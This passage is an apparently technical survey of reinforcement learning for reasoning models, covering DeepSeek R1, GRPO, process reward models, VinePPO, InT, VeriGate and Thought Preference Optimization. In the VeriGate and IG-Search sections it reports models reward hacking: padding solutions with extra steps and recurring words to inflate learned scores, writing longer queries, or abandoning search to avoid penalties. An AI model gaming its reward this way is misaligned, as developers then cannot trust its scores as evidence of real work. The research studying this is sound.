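DeepSeek-V3-Base may have picked up some of these habits from its training data, which included a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out imitation of earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before any such model was public. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so copying other models' long thoughts cannot be the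 whole explanation. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates abilities or brings out existing ones.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's thoughts were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. The reward did not discourage this, because the grading program checked only the boxed answer. The model was also weak outside mathematics, science and code.

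DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these faults. The table shows the percentage scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its response, and ArenaHard uses a judge model to compare open-ended responses.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
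|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable thoughts | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning with a language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Added reinforcement learning for reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

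The third stage is STaR on a large scale. DeepSeek sampled several outputs per question from Dev2, kept only the correct ones, and discarded those whose thoughts mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. It then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the remaining outputs, together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and similar tasks.

To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the thought that belong to the target language, and summed it directly with the other rewards. Ignoring the format reward, a right answer after a half-Chinese thought on an English question gets 1.5, while a wrong answer after a thought entirely in English gets 1, so the right answer still scores higher. But GRPO compares rollouts only within a group. If all four answers in a group are right and the thoughts are 90%, 80%, 95% and 85% English, the advantages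 are about +0.45, −1.34, +1.34 and −0.45. Language alone determines these advantages, and they are nearly as large as those correctness produces in other groups.

When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, the model's language stayed consistent, whereas language mixing got steadily worse without the reward. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, a loss the researchers accepted to make the output easier to read. R1 also scored more than nine points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, but several things had changed between the two models, and the language reward may have had little to do with the difference.

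Smaller models improved more from imitating R1's outputs than from the same kind of reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after ten thousand steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size scored 72.6% after training to imitate the 800,000 examples.

### OpenAI's o1 and the recipes after R1

OpenAI's o1 preceded R1 by several months, but far less is public about its training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 was trained with a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that works on the chain of thought, and that its results improve with more training and more time to think. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) adds that through training the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. That description fits R1-Zero equally well, but it doesn't specify which algorithm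 OpenAI used, or whether the reward came from final answers, individual steps or both.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that outside observers believed o1 had learned from human examples of step-by-step reasoning, as in OpenAI's 2023 work on grading each step. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1. This shows that a model can reach o1's standard without learning from such examples, but not how OpenAI trained o1.

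Developers of open models have kept DeepSeek's basic loop but changed parts of it. Lambert describes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy as standard in GRPO, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that call software tools while solving mathematics problems, omits it. The method keeps the group-normalized advantage, the clip and the rule-based checker. Omitting the penalty also saves memory, because only the policy has to be loaded, whereas PPO needs the policy, a reference copy and a value model, and GRPO with the penalty needs the first two.

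The tasks have changed more than the formula. Among the reports Lambert lists from the end of 2025, the MiMo-V2-Flash report describes large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which the model acts over several turns and sees the results, and the DeepSeek V3.2 report describes synthetic data for such tasks. K2-V2, from the same month, instead learned three levels of thinking effort through supervised fine-tuning alone. The shift towards agents continued into 2026, and it makes outputs much longer, which makes the crudest part of the method a bigger problem.

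### The same advantage for every token

A process reward scores each step, as an alternative to giving the whole rollout one advantage. *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO in which a second model scored the steps and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from that point to the end. DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 but abandoned them for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels cost too much to collect at scale. Finally, the policy can learn to exploit a model that grades steps, as it can any neural scorer, so the grader needs retraining. Guo and colleagues found such models useful for ranking finished outputs, and they say DeepSeek's failure with them does not prove that the approach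 cannot work. Their objections apply mainly to models that score a step from its text, and less to later methods that measure how a step changes the chance of success.

Uniform credit works despite its errors because they are random and average out over many rollouts, while the effect of a useful step remains. Suppose half the rollouts for a question contain a line that checks the arithmetic, and this line raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. The mean reward is 0.45, so rollouts with the check have an average advantage of +0.05 before any rescaling. A single reward varies by about 0.5 around its mean, ten times as much, so one rollout provides almost no information about the value of checking. But the noise in an average over $n$ rollouts shrinks as $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 rollouts that contain the check, the noise is as large as the effect, and with 10,000 it is a tenth as large.

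Random sampling keeps this method from reinforcing habits that merely accompany success. Given the text so far, chance decides whether the model writes a pointless line, much as a coin toss assigns patients in a medical trial, so in the long run the line gets no credit for the good start that came before it. R1-Zero's training averaged over 5.3 million rollouts, and its scores are what one would expect if most of the errors in assigning credit cancelled out.

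However, training does not remove a pointless line that does no harm. Its average advantage is zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. That fits a fault DeepSeek admits in R1, which still generates too much reasoning for simple questions.

Longer outputs need more averaging. Each token adds its own noisy term to the update, all multiplied by the same advantage, while the contribution of a decisive step stays the same size. If the terms are about equally noisy, the number of rollouts needed to see that step's effect grows in proportion to the length. School arithmetic typically takes 500 tokens, and R1 averages 23,000 on AIME 2025, so the longer outputs need about 46 times as many rollouts. Each rollout is also 46 times as long, so the model has to write some 2,100 times as much text. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests why a method that needed little compute for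 *DeepSeekMath*, which capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, needs much more for long thoughts.

Agent tasks can be even longer. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which the model took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the model makes a fatal mistake in the third turn, every other turn gets the same penalty, even if the rest of its work was sound. Developers can't always solve this by sampling more attempts, because a website or database may not return to its earlier state for another try. Of the 56 methods in Zhang's survey for assigning credit more precisely, 35 deal wholly or partly with agents, and 21 with reasoning alone.

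## Scoring each step by its effect on success

We can judge a step in a thought by whether it is correct or by whether it makes a right final answer more likely. The two tests usually give the same result, but not always. Suppose a model adding up the primes below 20 has already listed all eight and then remarks that most of them are odd. The remark is true but doesn't make the right sum more likely. If the model counts 1 as a prime but nearly always notices the mistake two lines later, the false step barely lowers the chance of a right answer. A true step can even make a right answer less likely, for instance by starting a long calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

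A process reward model (PRM) is a network that reads a partial solution and scores its latest step. The labels in its training data determine what the score measures, and developers have built training data for each of the two questions.

### Labels for correctness

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had people read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and label the individual steps. It accepted only labellers who agreed with its own reference labels at least 75% of the time. After filtering, the dataset contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

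Labels on this scale are expensive, so some newer methods let a program judge correctness. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a model that reads proofs written in ordinary language. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check, for example, whether an equation holds or whether a quoted passage appears in its source. These rules don't estimate whether the model will eventually succeed. Adding these checks to the outcome reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, from 57.73% to 60.18%.

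Reading a step is a less reliable way to judge whether it helps than measuring its effect on success. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents while they reason, compares one model's step labels with a frontier model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the raters had to decide whether the text added useful new information.

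### Estimating an effect by finishing the solution

Nobody needs to read the step to find out whether it helps. A program can take the partial solution $s$, have the model complete it $N$ times, and count how often the answer is right:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is 1 if completion $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The result estimates the value of $s$, the chance of success from that point. If 4 of 10 completions succeed from the text before a step and 7 of 10 succeed from the text after it, the step's estimated effect is $0.7-0.4=+0.3$. The remark about odd primes does not change the chance of success, so its effect is 0.

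Write $s_0$ for the prompt and $s_t$ for the text after $t$ steps. The effect of step $t$ is

$$A_t=V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

After the last step nothing remains to be sampled, so the value is simply the reward $R$. When the effects are added up, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t=R-V(s_0)$$

The right-hand side is the advantage that REINFORCE gives to every token when the baseline is the model's success rate on that prompt. Scoring by effect divides this total among the steps instead of giving all of it to each one.

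In the two-thought example, thought A has a value of 0.20 and the prompt has a value of 0.44. When A leads to a right answer, REINFORCE gives the whole output an advantage of +0.56. Scoring by effect gives the thought $0.20-0.44=-0.24$ and the answer $1-0.20=+0.80$, which also adds up to +0.56. Training then makes A less likely even though the answer was right. With exact values, the one rollout in five that pushed the choice of thought in the wrong direction under REINFORCE now pushes it in the right direction.

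However, these values can only be estimated. With ten completions on each side, the typical error in the difference is about 0.2, so a useless step can easily look helpful or harmful. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes a hundred times as many completions.

### Math-Shepherd and values as labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used completions to replace human labellers. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a separate model, the completer, finished each partial solution eight times. They considered both a soft label, which is the fraction of completions that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds. They trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly because these fit a standard language-model training program, and found that using soft labels made little difference.

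A hard label depends heavily on the number of completions. If each completion from a partial solution has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, and with enough completions nearly every step would count as good. The researchers saw this effect when they checked 160 steps by hand, where hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer and less accurate with more completions.

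Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions, trained process reward models on them, and used one to reward each step during PPO training of Mistral-7B. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from a model that scored whole solutions. On GSM8K it rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8%. Rewarding each step therefore improved accuracy by about two points more than rewarding whole solutions.

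The PRM could also choose among 256 finished outputs, but it lost its advantage over a plain vote after the reinforcement training. Before the training, the PRM picked the right answer for 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for the vote. Afterward, the vote led by 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

Math-Shepherd labels each step with the chance of success after it, rather than the change in that chance. A redundant step written when the chance is already 0.7 gets a soft label of 0.7. If training adds up the step scores, a model can raise its total by adding harmless steps. Scoring the change would give those steps zero. Zhang describes PURE, a 2025 method that uses the lowest of the remaining step scores instead of their sum to avoid this problem, so extra steps cannot make up for a bad one.

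Developers still use completions to label steps. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reveal software bugs, labels each step by comparing its success rate with the rate before it. Human checkers reviewed 450 of these labels and changed 46.

### VinePPO and fresh continuations

PPO already assigns credit within a thought, because its value model predicts the final reward from an unfinished output. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate those predictions are. The researchers trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and closely estimated the true value of each partial solution from 256 completions. By the end of training, the value model's predictions came within 0.05 of that estimate about 65% of the time. The researchers also had the value model pick the best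 of five possible next steps sampled from the same point, and for most of training it did little better than a random choice.

This result helps explain why GRPO can discard the value model and lose so little performance. The value model had looked good on a standard statistic, explaining 70–90% of the variation in rewards, but a model can do that by learning which problems are hard without learning which steps help. The value model's errors also grew later in the solution, where the text is less like its training data.

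VinePPO removes the value model. At each step boundary, it samples $K=9$ fresh continuations of the text so far from the current policy and uses their average reward as the value at that point. Every token in a step is credited with the value after the step minus the value before it. The policy does not train on the continuations. Everything else in PPO stays the same, so any difference in results comes from the credit assignment. The method works because a language model can continue from any text. Other uses of reinforcement learning rarely allow sampling from an intermediate point, since a robot, for example, cannot return to the middle of a fall.

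The method scored higher than PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, for both the 7-billion-parameter model and one with 1.1 billion. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and the smaller one in nine times fewer, so total training time fell by factors of 1.51 and 3.0, respectively. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 made the smaller model more accurate and shortened the time it needed to learn.

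Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one of their examples, one step contained the key idea, and every continuation after it was correct. Giving every step equal credit would have reinforced the surrounding steps just as strongly as that one.

### Progress under another policy

A step's effect depends on which model finishes the solution. Suppose a weak model takes a step that opens the way to a proof but never completes it. All ten of its continuations from before the step fail, as do all ten from after it, so the step's effect is 0. A somewhat better model might succeed in 3 of 10 continuations from before the same step and 6 of 10 from after it, for an effect of +0.3. A very strong model might succeed in all ten from both points, so the effect would again be 0.

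*Rewarding Progress* (2024) builds on this dependence. It argues that a process reward should measure progress, the change in the chance of success, and that a policy other than the one in training should supply the continuations. This other policy is the prover, here written $\mu$:

$$A_t^{\mu}=V^{\mu}(s_t)-V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})$$

A process advantage verifier is a network trained to predict this difference, so it needs no continuations once trained. Search that used these verifiers to decide which partial solutions to extend was more than 8% more accurate than search that used models that scored outcomes, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. These figures are for search with a fixed model. For reinforcement learning, the paper gives a theoretical argument that a good prover also improves exploration, because steps can earn credit before the policy can use them.

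Math-Shepherd also used a separate model as its completer, for practical reasons, and larger completers produced better labels. But Math-Shepherd scored a step by the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point, whereas *Rewarding Progress* scores it by how much the step changed that chance.

### The cost of long thoughts

VinePPO's sampling was practical because its thoughts were short. For a school arithmetic solution with five steps and 500 tokens, sampling nine continuations at each step produces 45. Because they start at different points, they average about half the solution's length and total some 11,000 extra tokens, about 22 times the length of the solution. For a thought of 23,000 tokens and 100 steps, the same procedure generates over 10 million tokens, or 450 times the original length. Scoring groups of steps together reduces the number of tokens needed but assigns credit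 less precisely.

Using a PRM moves the computation to an earlier stage. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that developers of one recent series of PRMs used about three million rollouts and a complex filtering procedure. They add that existing PRMs tend to do badly on difficult problems, where outcome rewards provide the least information.

For agents, each continuation may also require repeating real actions, such as running code or calling a web service. AgentPRM, another method in Zhang's survey, therefore trains its scorer without continuations, by moving the scorer's prediction at each turn towards its prediction at the next. Its developers report that this needed an eighth as many samples as training on labels from continuations. Because the scorer learns from its own predictions, errors in later ones can spread to earlier ones.

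### InT and the first wrong step

If the model never solves a problem, continuations can't show which steps helped, because the estimated value is 0 before and after every step. Yang and colleagues built a training set of such olympiad-level problems. At the start of training, more than 80% of the rollout groups contained no success. In over 60% of failed rollouts, the first mistake came after the 50th step, so much of the failed work was sound. Even an accurate score would be of limited use here, because training on it can make a bad step less likely but does not supply a better one.

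Their method, intervention training (InT), has the model write the better step itself. The researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its own failed solution and a reference solution. They asked it to check each step, find the first wrong one and write a single replacement. A model can often do this for a problem it cannot solve, because comparing two texts is easier than finding a solution. The researchers discarded any replacement that contained the final answer.

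They tried the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, and continued the solutions from several starting points.

| Text before the continuation | Continuations that succeeded, % | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps only | 0.0726 | 31 |
| Correct steps and the original wrong step | 0.0713 | 29 |
| Correct steps and a replacement | 1.56 | 80 |
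| Correct steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171 | 47 |

The first two rows show that a wrong step can have little effect on success. Removing the first wrong step hardly changed the chance of success, because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. Comparing it with a good replacement does show a difference, but only of 1.5 percentage points. Nine continuations from a typical replacement would all fail 87% of the time, so VinePPO's usual sample would rarely detect the gain.

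For training, the researchers kept the replacements from which at least one of 32 continuations had succeeded, which left 1,076 problems. If $z_t$ is step $t$ of the failed thought, $k$ is the position of the first mistake and $\tilde z_k$ is the replacement, fine-tuning raises

$$\sum_{t<k}\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid p,z_{<t})+\log\pi_\theta(\tilde z_k\mid p,z_{<k})$$

The model learns to write the correct steps and then the replacement, and the training text stops there. Of 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202 at least once, while a model whose training text included the rest of the successful solution solved only 111. The researchers had expected copying a complete ending to narrow the model's later search.

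The fine-tuned model then went through 400 steps of ordinary GRPO. On 40 problems chosen from IMO-AnswerBench, a test at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the original model scored 11.68%. GRPO alone raised the score to 23.46%, and InT followed by GRPO raised it to 25.62%. Most of the improvement of nearly 14 points therefore came from the shared reinforcement learning. Over four tests that the model had not trained on, the original model averaged 25.1%, GRPO alone 32.0%, and InT followed by GRPO 34.9%, so InT added about three points.

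These three points do not measure credit assignment alone, because InT also draws information from the reference solutions. But imitating those solutions did not help. A model trained to imitate them and then trained with GRPO averaged 21.2%, less than it had scored before any training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the style of the human solutions, which were so improbable under the model that imitating them disturbed its own way of reasoning. InT's replacements, by contrast, are usually under 200 tokens long and come from the model itself.

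### VeriGate and learned scores behind an answer check

Groups in which every rollout fails are common on less extreme problems too. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in about two-thirds of groups. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems, and that one pass of GRPO training over the data reduced this only to 39.9%.

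VeriGate lets a PRM act on these groups and nowhere else. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If all the answers are right, there is no update. If all are wrong, the PRM scores the steps. Write $r_{i,k}$ for its score for step $k$ of rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Each step is credited with its own score and those of all later steps, and the program then normalizes the totals across the group:

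$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}r_{i,k}\qquad\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean of all the totals in the group, and $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains in accuracy across six mathematics tests of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. A few low baseline scores can inflate such averages. For instance, the larger model's 50% gain on AIME 2024 came from solving three problems out of 30 instead of two. The average gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

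Comparing versions of the method on the smaller model is more informative. Two of the versions multiply the scores of all steps into one score for the whole rollout.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy on six tests, % |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| One PRM score per rollout, on every problem | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per rollout, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
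| Separate step scores, on every problem | 21.7 |
| Separate step scores, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Using the PRM on every problem produced a worse model than training without it, whether or not the step scores were kept separate. Limiting it to groups where every answer was wrong added 16.7 points in one case and 6.1 in the other. With that limit in place, scoring the steps separately added 1.1 points. Most of VeriGate's benefit therefore comes from choosing when to use the PRM, and much less comes from scoring steps separately.

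The cause is reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that answer checks had removed this problem and PRMs bring it back at the level of steps. Agrawal and colleagues observed reward hacking directly on a set of hard problems, where training against the single PRM score raised that score rapidly but left the rate of right answers nearly flat. The wrong solutions that earned high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and certain recurring words.

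To check whether VeriGate's solutions were better, the researchers scored them with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's. It gave VeriGate's solutions an average of 0.14 and those from the model trained on the single score only 0.03, although the PRM used in training had scored the latter higher. This suggests that VeriGate exploited its PRM less. However, the two models reached the right answer in only 1.6% and 1.7% of cases, so the only evidence here for better reasoning is the second PRM's scores.

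The normalization offers some protection, because a trick that raises every total in a group by the same amount does not change the advantages. But it does not correct for differences in length. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a four-step solution has a total of 2, and the first step of an eight-step solution has a total of 4. The formula then favours the first step of the longer solution, even though none of its steps was better.

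### Different quantities called credit

Some methods avoid both continuations and a trained scorer by measuring how a step changes the probability of the reference answer. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, apply this to a model that searches for documents while it reasons. Their reward for a search is

$$\mathrm{IG}=\log\pi(a^\star\mid d)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi(a^\star\mid d_j)$$

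where $d$ stands for the documents the search found together with the model's summary of them, and $d_j$ for documents and a summary taken from a search on another question. The rest of the text stays the same in every term. Since the program only has to read off the probability of a short answer, the reward added 6.4% to training time. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions reached 43.0%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method with step-level credit.

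The model can also exploit this reward. When Liang and colleagues penalized unhelpful searches at full strength, the model could stop searching, so they cut the penalty to a tenth. They also divided the reward by the length of the query, because the model could otherwise earn more reward by writing longer queries.

Zhang argues that such information gain, the value a network predicts, and the causal contribution of a step are separate quantities, and that researchers should not treat them all as "credit". Suppose a model has listed the primes below 20 and is certain to add them correctly if it continues. Its next line works out the sum, 77. If the program prompts for an answer just before and just after this line, the probability the model gives 77 may rise from 30% to 99%, which is a large information gain. But if the program deletes the line and lets the model continue, the model does the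 addition in the next line and still succeeds, so the deleted line's causal contribution is 0. A PRM that has learned to reward neat layouts might give a high score to a line with no information gain and no causal contribution.

Any of these quantities may be useful for training, but the distinction matters when someone claims that a particular step caused a success. Zhang describes an experiment that would support such a claim. The experimenter restores the system to its exact state before the step, then runs it once with the actual step and once with a substitute drawn by a rule fixed in advance. The same model continues in both cases, with the same length limit, answer check and treatment of chance. The difference in reward, averaged over many repetitions, is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect relative to that substitute and that way of continuing.

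VinePPO comes close to this condition, since it restarts from the same text and lets the same policy continue. But Zhang points out that feeding the text back into a model does not necessarily restore the internal state it had while writing, and cites 2026 work by Matteson showing that this can add noise to the estimates. Researchers can measure the noise by repeating branches that ought to be identical. InT's table also compares continuations from the same text, with a wrong step and with its replacement. A PRM's score and an information gain are only indirect evidence of a causal effect until someone has checked them against such comparisons. (Cutting a finished model's thought short to see whether the answer changes is a related experiment, but it tests a thought without training on the result.)

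With agents, the text may leave out something that decides the outcome. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards can then fail to show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden setting is on half the time, and an agent happens to press a button exactly when it is on and succeeds on every attempt. If the button was necessary when the setting was on and harmless when it was off, pressing it raises the success rate by 50 points on average. If the button was unnecessary when the setting was on and would have ruined the attempt when it was off, pressing it lowers the rate by 50 points. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which is true. The researcher has to restore the hidden setting and try the other action.

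## Thought Preference Optimization and thoughts the judge never sees

Measuring a step by its effect on success requires a way to recognize success. For a poem, a meal plan or a marketing email, this is usually a judge model's score for the response. The thought before the response gets no separate score.

Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), which Wu, Lan and colleagues introduced in *Thinking LLMs* (2024), trains thoughts this way. The experiments also provide an unusually clear comparison of prompting and training. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without a prompt to think. They then trained one copy to think first and another to respond directly, using the same judge, instructions and training method for both.

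### From eight samples to one pair

Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally responds without writing out its thoughts first, so the researchers started by prompting it for them. The generic prompt told the model that it could write down its thought process before responding. The specific prompt asked for a draft response and an evaluation of that draft. Both required a fixed marker before the final response so that a program could find where the thought ended.

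The model wrote eight outputs for each instruction. A program removed the thoughts and passed the responses to a judge. In the main experiments the judge was ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores one response at a time. The researchers also tried the Self-Taught Evaluator, a larger model that compares two responses, and converted its comparisons into scores. The program then restored the thoughts to the best and worst responses and used the two complete outputs as a training pair.

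The model learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers had usually trained a reward model on comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does without the separate reward model by treating the policy as an implicit one. An output's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, often the one that training starts from, and $\beta$ is a constant. Write $a$ for the response, and mark the preferred output with a plus and the rejected one with a minus. The difference between their implicit rewards is

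$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^+,a^+\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+,a^+\mid p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^-,a^-\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-,a^-\mid p)}\right]$$

and training minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. This is the same preference formula that developers use to train judges. Each step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z^+,a^+\mid p)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z^-,a^-\mid p)\big]$$

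If the model starts identical to the reference, $m$ is 0 and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. Once $m$ reaches 2, the factor has fallen to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well. Since only the difference counts, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred output, as long as that of the rejected one falls further. Wu and colleagues tried a variant that prevents this by also training the model to imitate the preferred output. After one round, the variant scored almost the same as DPO on AlpacaEval, at 31.6% compared with 32.0%.

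Each round used 5,000 new instructions and fresh outputs from the latest model, for up to four rounds.

### Why the judge reads only the response

Wu and colleagues had no judge that could evaluate thoughts. Training one would have required examples of human thoughts, which are hard to collect because people usually leave them out of what they write. Thoughts that work for people also might not work for a language model. The researchers' goal was better responses, and scoring thoughts separately could have pulled training away from that goal. A hidden thought can contain mistakes, abandoned drafts and doubts about the question, which a user wouldn't want in the response.

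Bhaskar, Ye and Chen later tested this choice in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to think before responding. Its average score on seven tests was 42.1 when the reward model read only the response during training, and 36.4 when the same reward model also read the thought. They suggest that the reward model was poorly calibrated for judging thoughts.

### What thought training added

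The table shows TPO's win rates, in percent, by round, with ArmoRM as the judge and instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Both tests use GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with reference responses. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| Test and training | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, direct | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
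| AlpacaEval, generic thoughts | 17.3 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaEval, specific thoughts | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Arena-Hard, direct | 20.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| Arena-Hard, generic thoughts | 14.1 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Arena-Hard, specific thoughts | 12.4 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 37.3 |

Before training, the generic prompt lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.6 points, from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the best thinking model scored 52.5%, 4.1 points higher than the best direct model at 48.4%. Most of the improvement over the original model did not come from thoughts, since direct training added 23.5 points without them.

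On AlpacaEval, both thinking models scored below the direct model after the first round and above it from the second round on. The two best scores come from different rounds. After round 4, the lead was only 2.4 points, and the direct model was still improving.

The Arena-Hard results are weaker. The best thinking model beat the best direct one by 37.3% to 33.0%, but the model with generic thoughts never overtook the direct model. The researchers also trained models on synthetic instructions, once with each judge. After four rounds, all four thinking models led their direct counterparts on AlpacaEval, but only the one with specific thoughts led on Arena-Hard. With the Self-Taught Evaluator, the thinking model fell to 24.3% while the direct one reached 33.2%. The 4.3-point gain on Arena-Hard therefore comes from the most favourable of four set-ups.

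To see which requests benefited from thinking, Wu and colleagues sorted unseen instructions into 20 categories and had GPT-4 compare the thinking and direct models. The thinking model did well in marketing, health and translation, where chain-of-thought prompting had shown little benefit, as well as in research and mathematics. But the category rankings changed considerably with the judge and the thought prompt. Only a few categories improved consistently, including mathematics, translation and reasoning.

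Thinking models did worse than the original model on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check. The original model scored 79.2%. The thinking model that did best on AlpacaEval, which used specific thoughts, scored 70.6% after four rounds, while two models with generic thoughts scored 78.2% and 78.5%. The losses were much larger when the question ended with an instruction to output only the number. The original model then scored 69.7%, a model with direct training 51.3%, and the thinking models between 10.2% and 43.4%. Only 2.2% of the training instructions concerned mathematics, and the researchers conclude that their set-up was unsuited to it. The results also show that a judge can prefer a model's responses to mathematical requests even though the model has become worse at solving problems.

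Training on open-ended requests doesn't have to cause such losses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B mainly on instruction-following, writing and decision-making prompts. The model's GSM8K score rose from 96.4% to 96.6%, and its AIME 2024 score from 80.7% to 81.3%.

### How a score reaches a thought nobody graded

Like REINFORCE, DPO assigns credit uniformly across the thought and the response. It multiplies the gradient of the whole output's log-probability by one factor, positive for the preferred output and negative for the rejected one. A thought therefore becomes more likely when its response is preferred, whether or not the thought helped.

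Suppose a user asks for a retirement toast, and the model starts half its thoughts with an outline and half by restating the request. The judge's scores for the responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging 6.5 after an outline and 6.0 after a restatement. When one response of each kind is compared, the one written after an outline scores higher 64% of the time. In the other 36% of comparisons, training makes outlines less likely even though they help on average.

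The restatement still wins the majority about 11% of the time with ten such comparisons, but less than 1% of the time with a hundred. A phrase that has no effect, such as "Okay, let's tackle this", will win at least seven out of ten comparisons 17% of the time. Winning that large a share by chance also becomes less likely with more comparisons.

Taking the best and worst of eight outputs makes each pair more informative. In the toast example, when the two selected thoughts differ, the preferred one contains the outline about 80% of the time instead of 64%. However, the other six outputs go unused.

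TPO makes only one pair per instruction, so it can't establish that an outline helps with this particular toast. It can learn that outlines tend to help with toasts, emails and essays, because the same weights produce all these thoughts. Each round goes over its pairs up to ten times, but this only repeats any lucky results, and correcting them requires new samples. TPO also draws only one response per thought, unlike *Latent Thought Credit*, so it can't distinguish a good thought from an ordinary one followed by a lucky response.

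### Biased judges and shared weights

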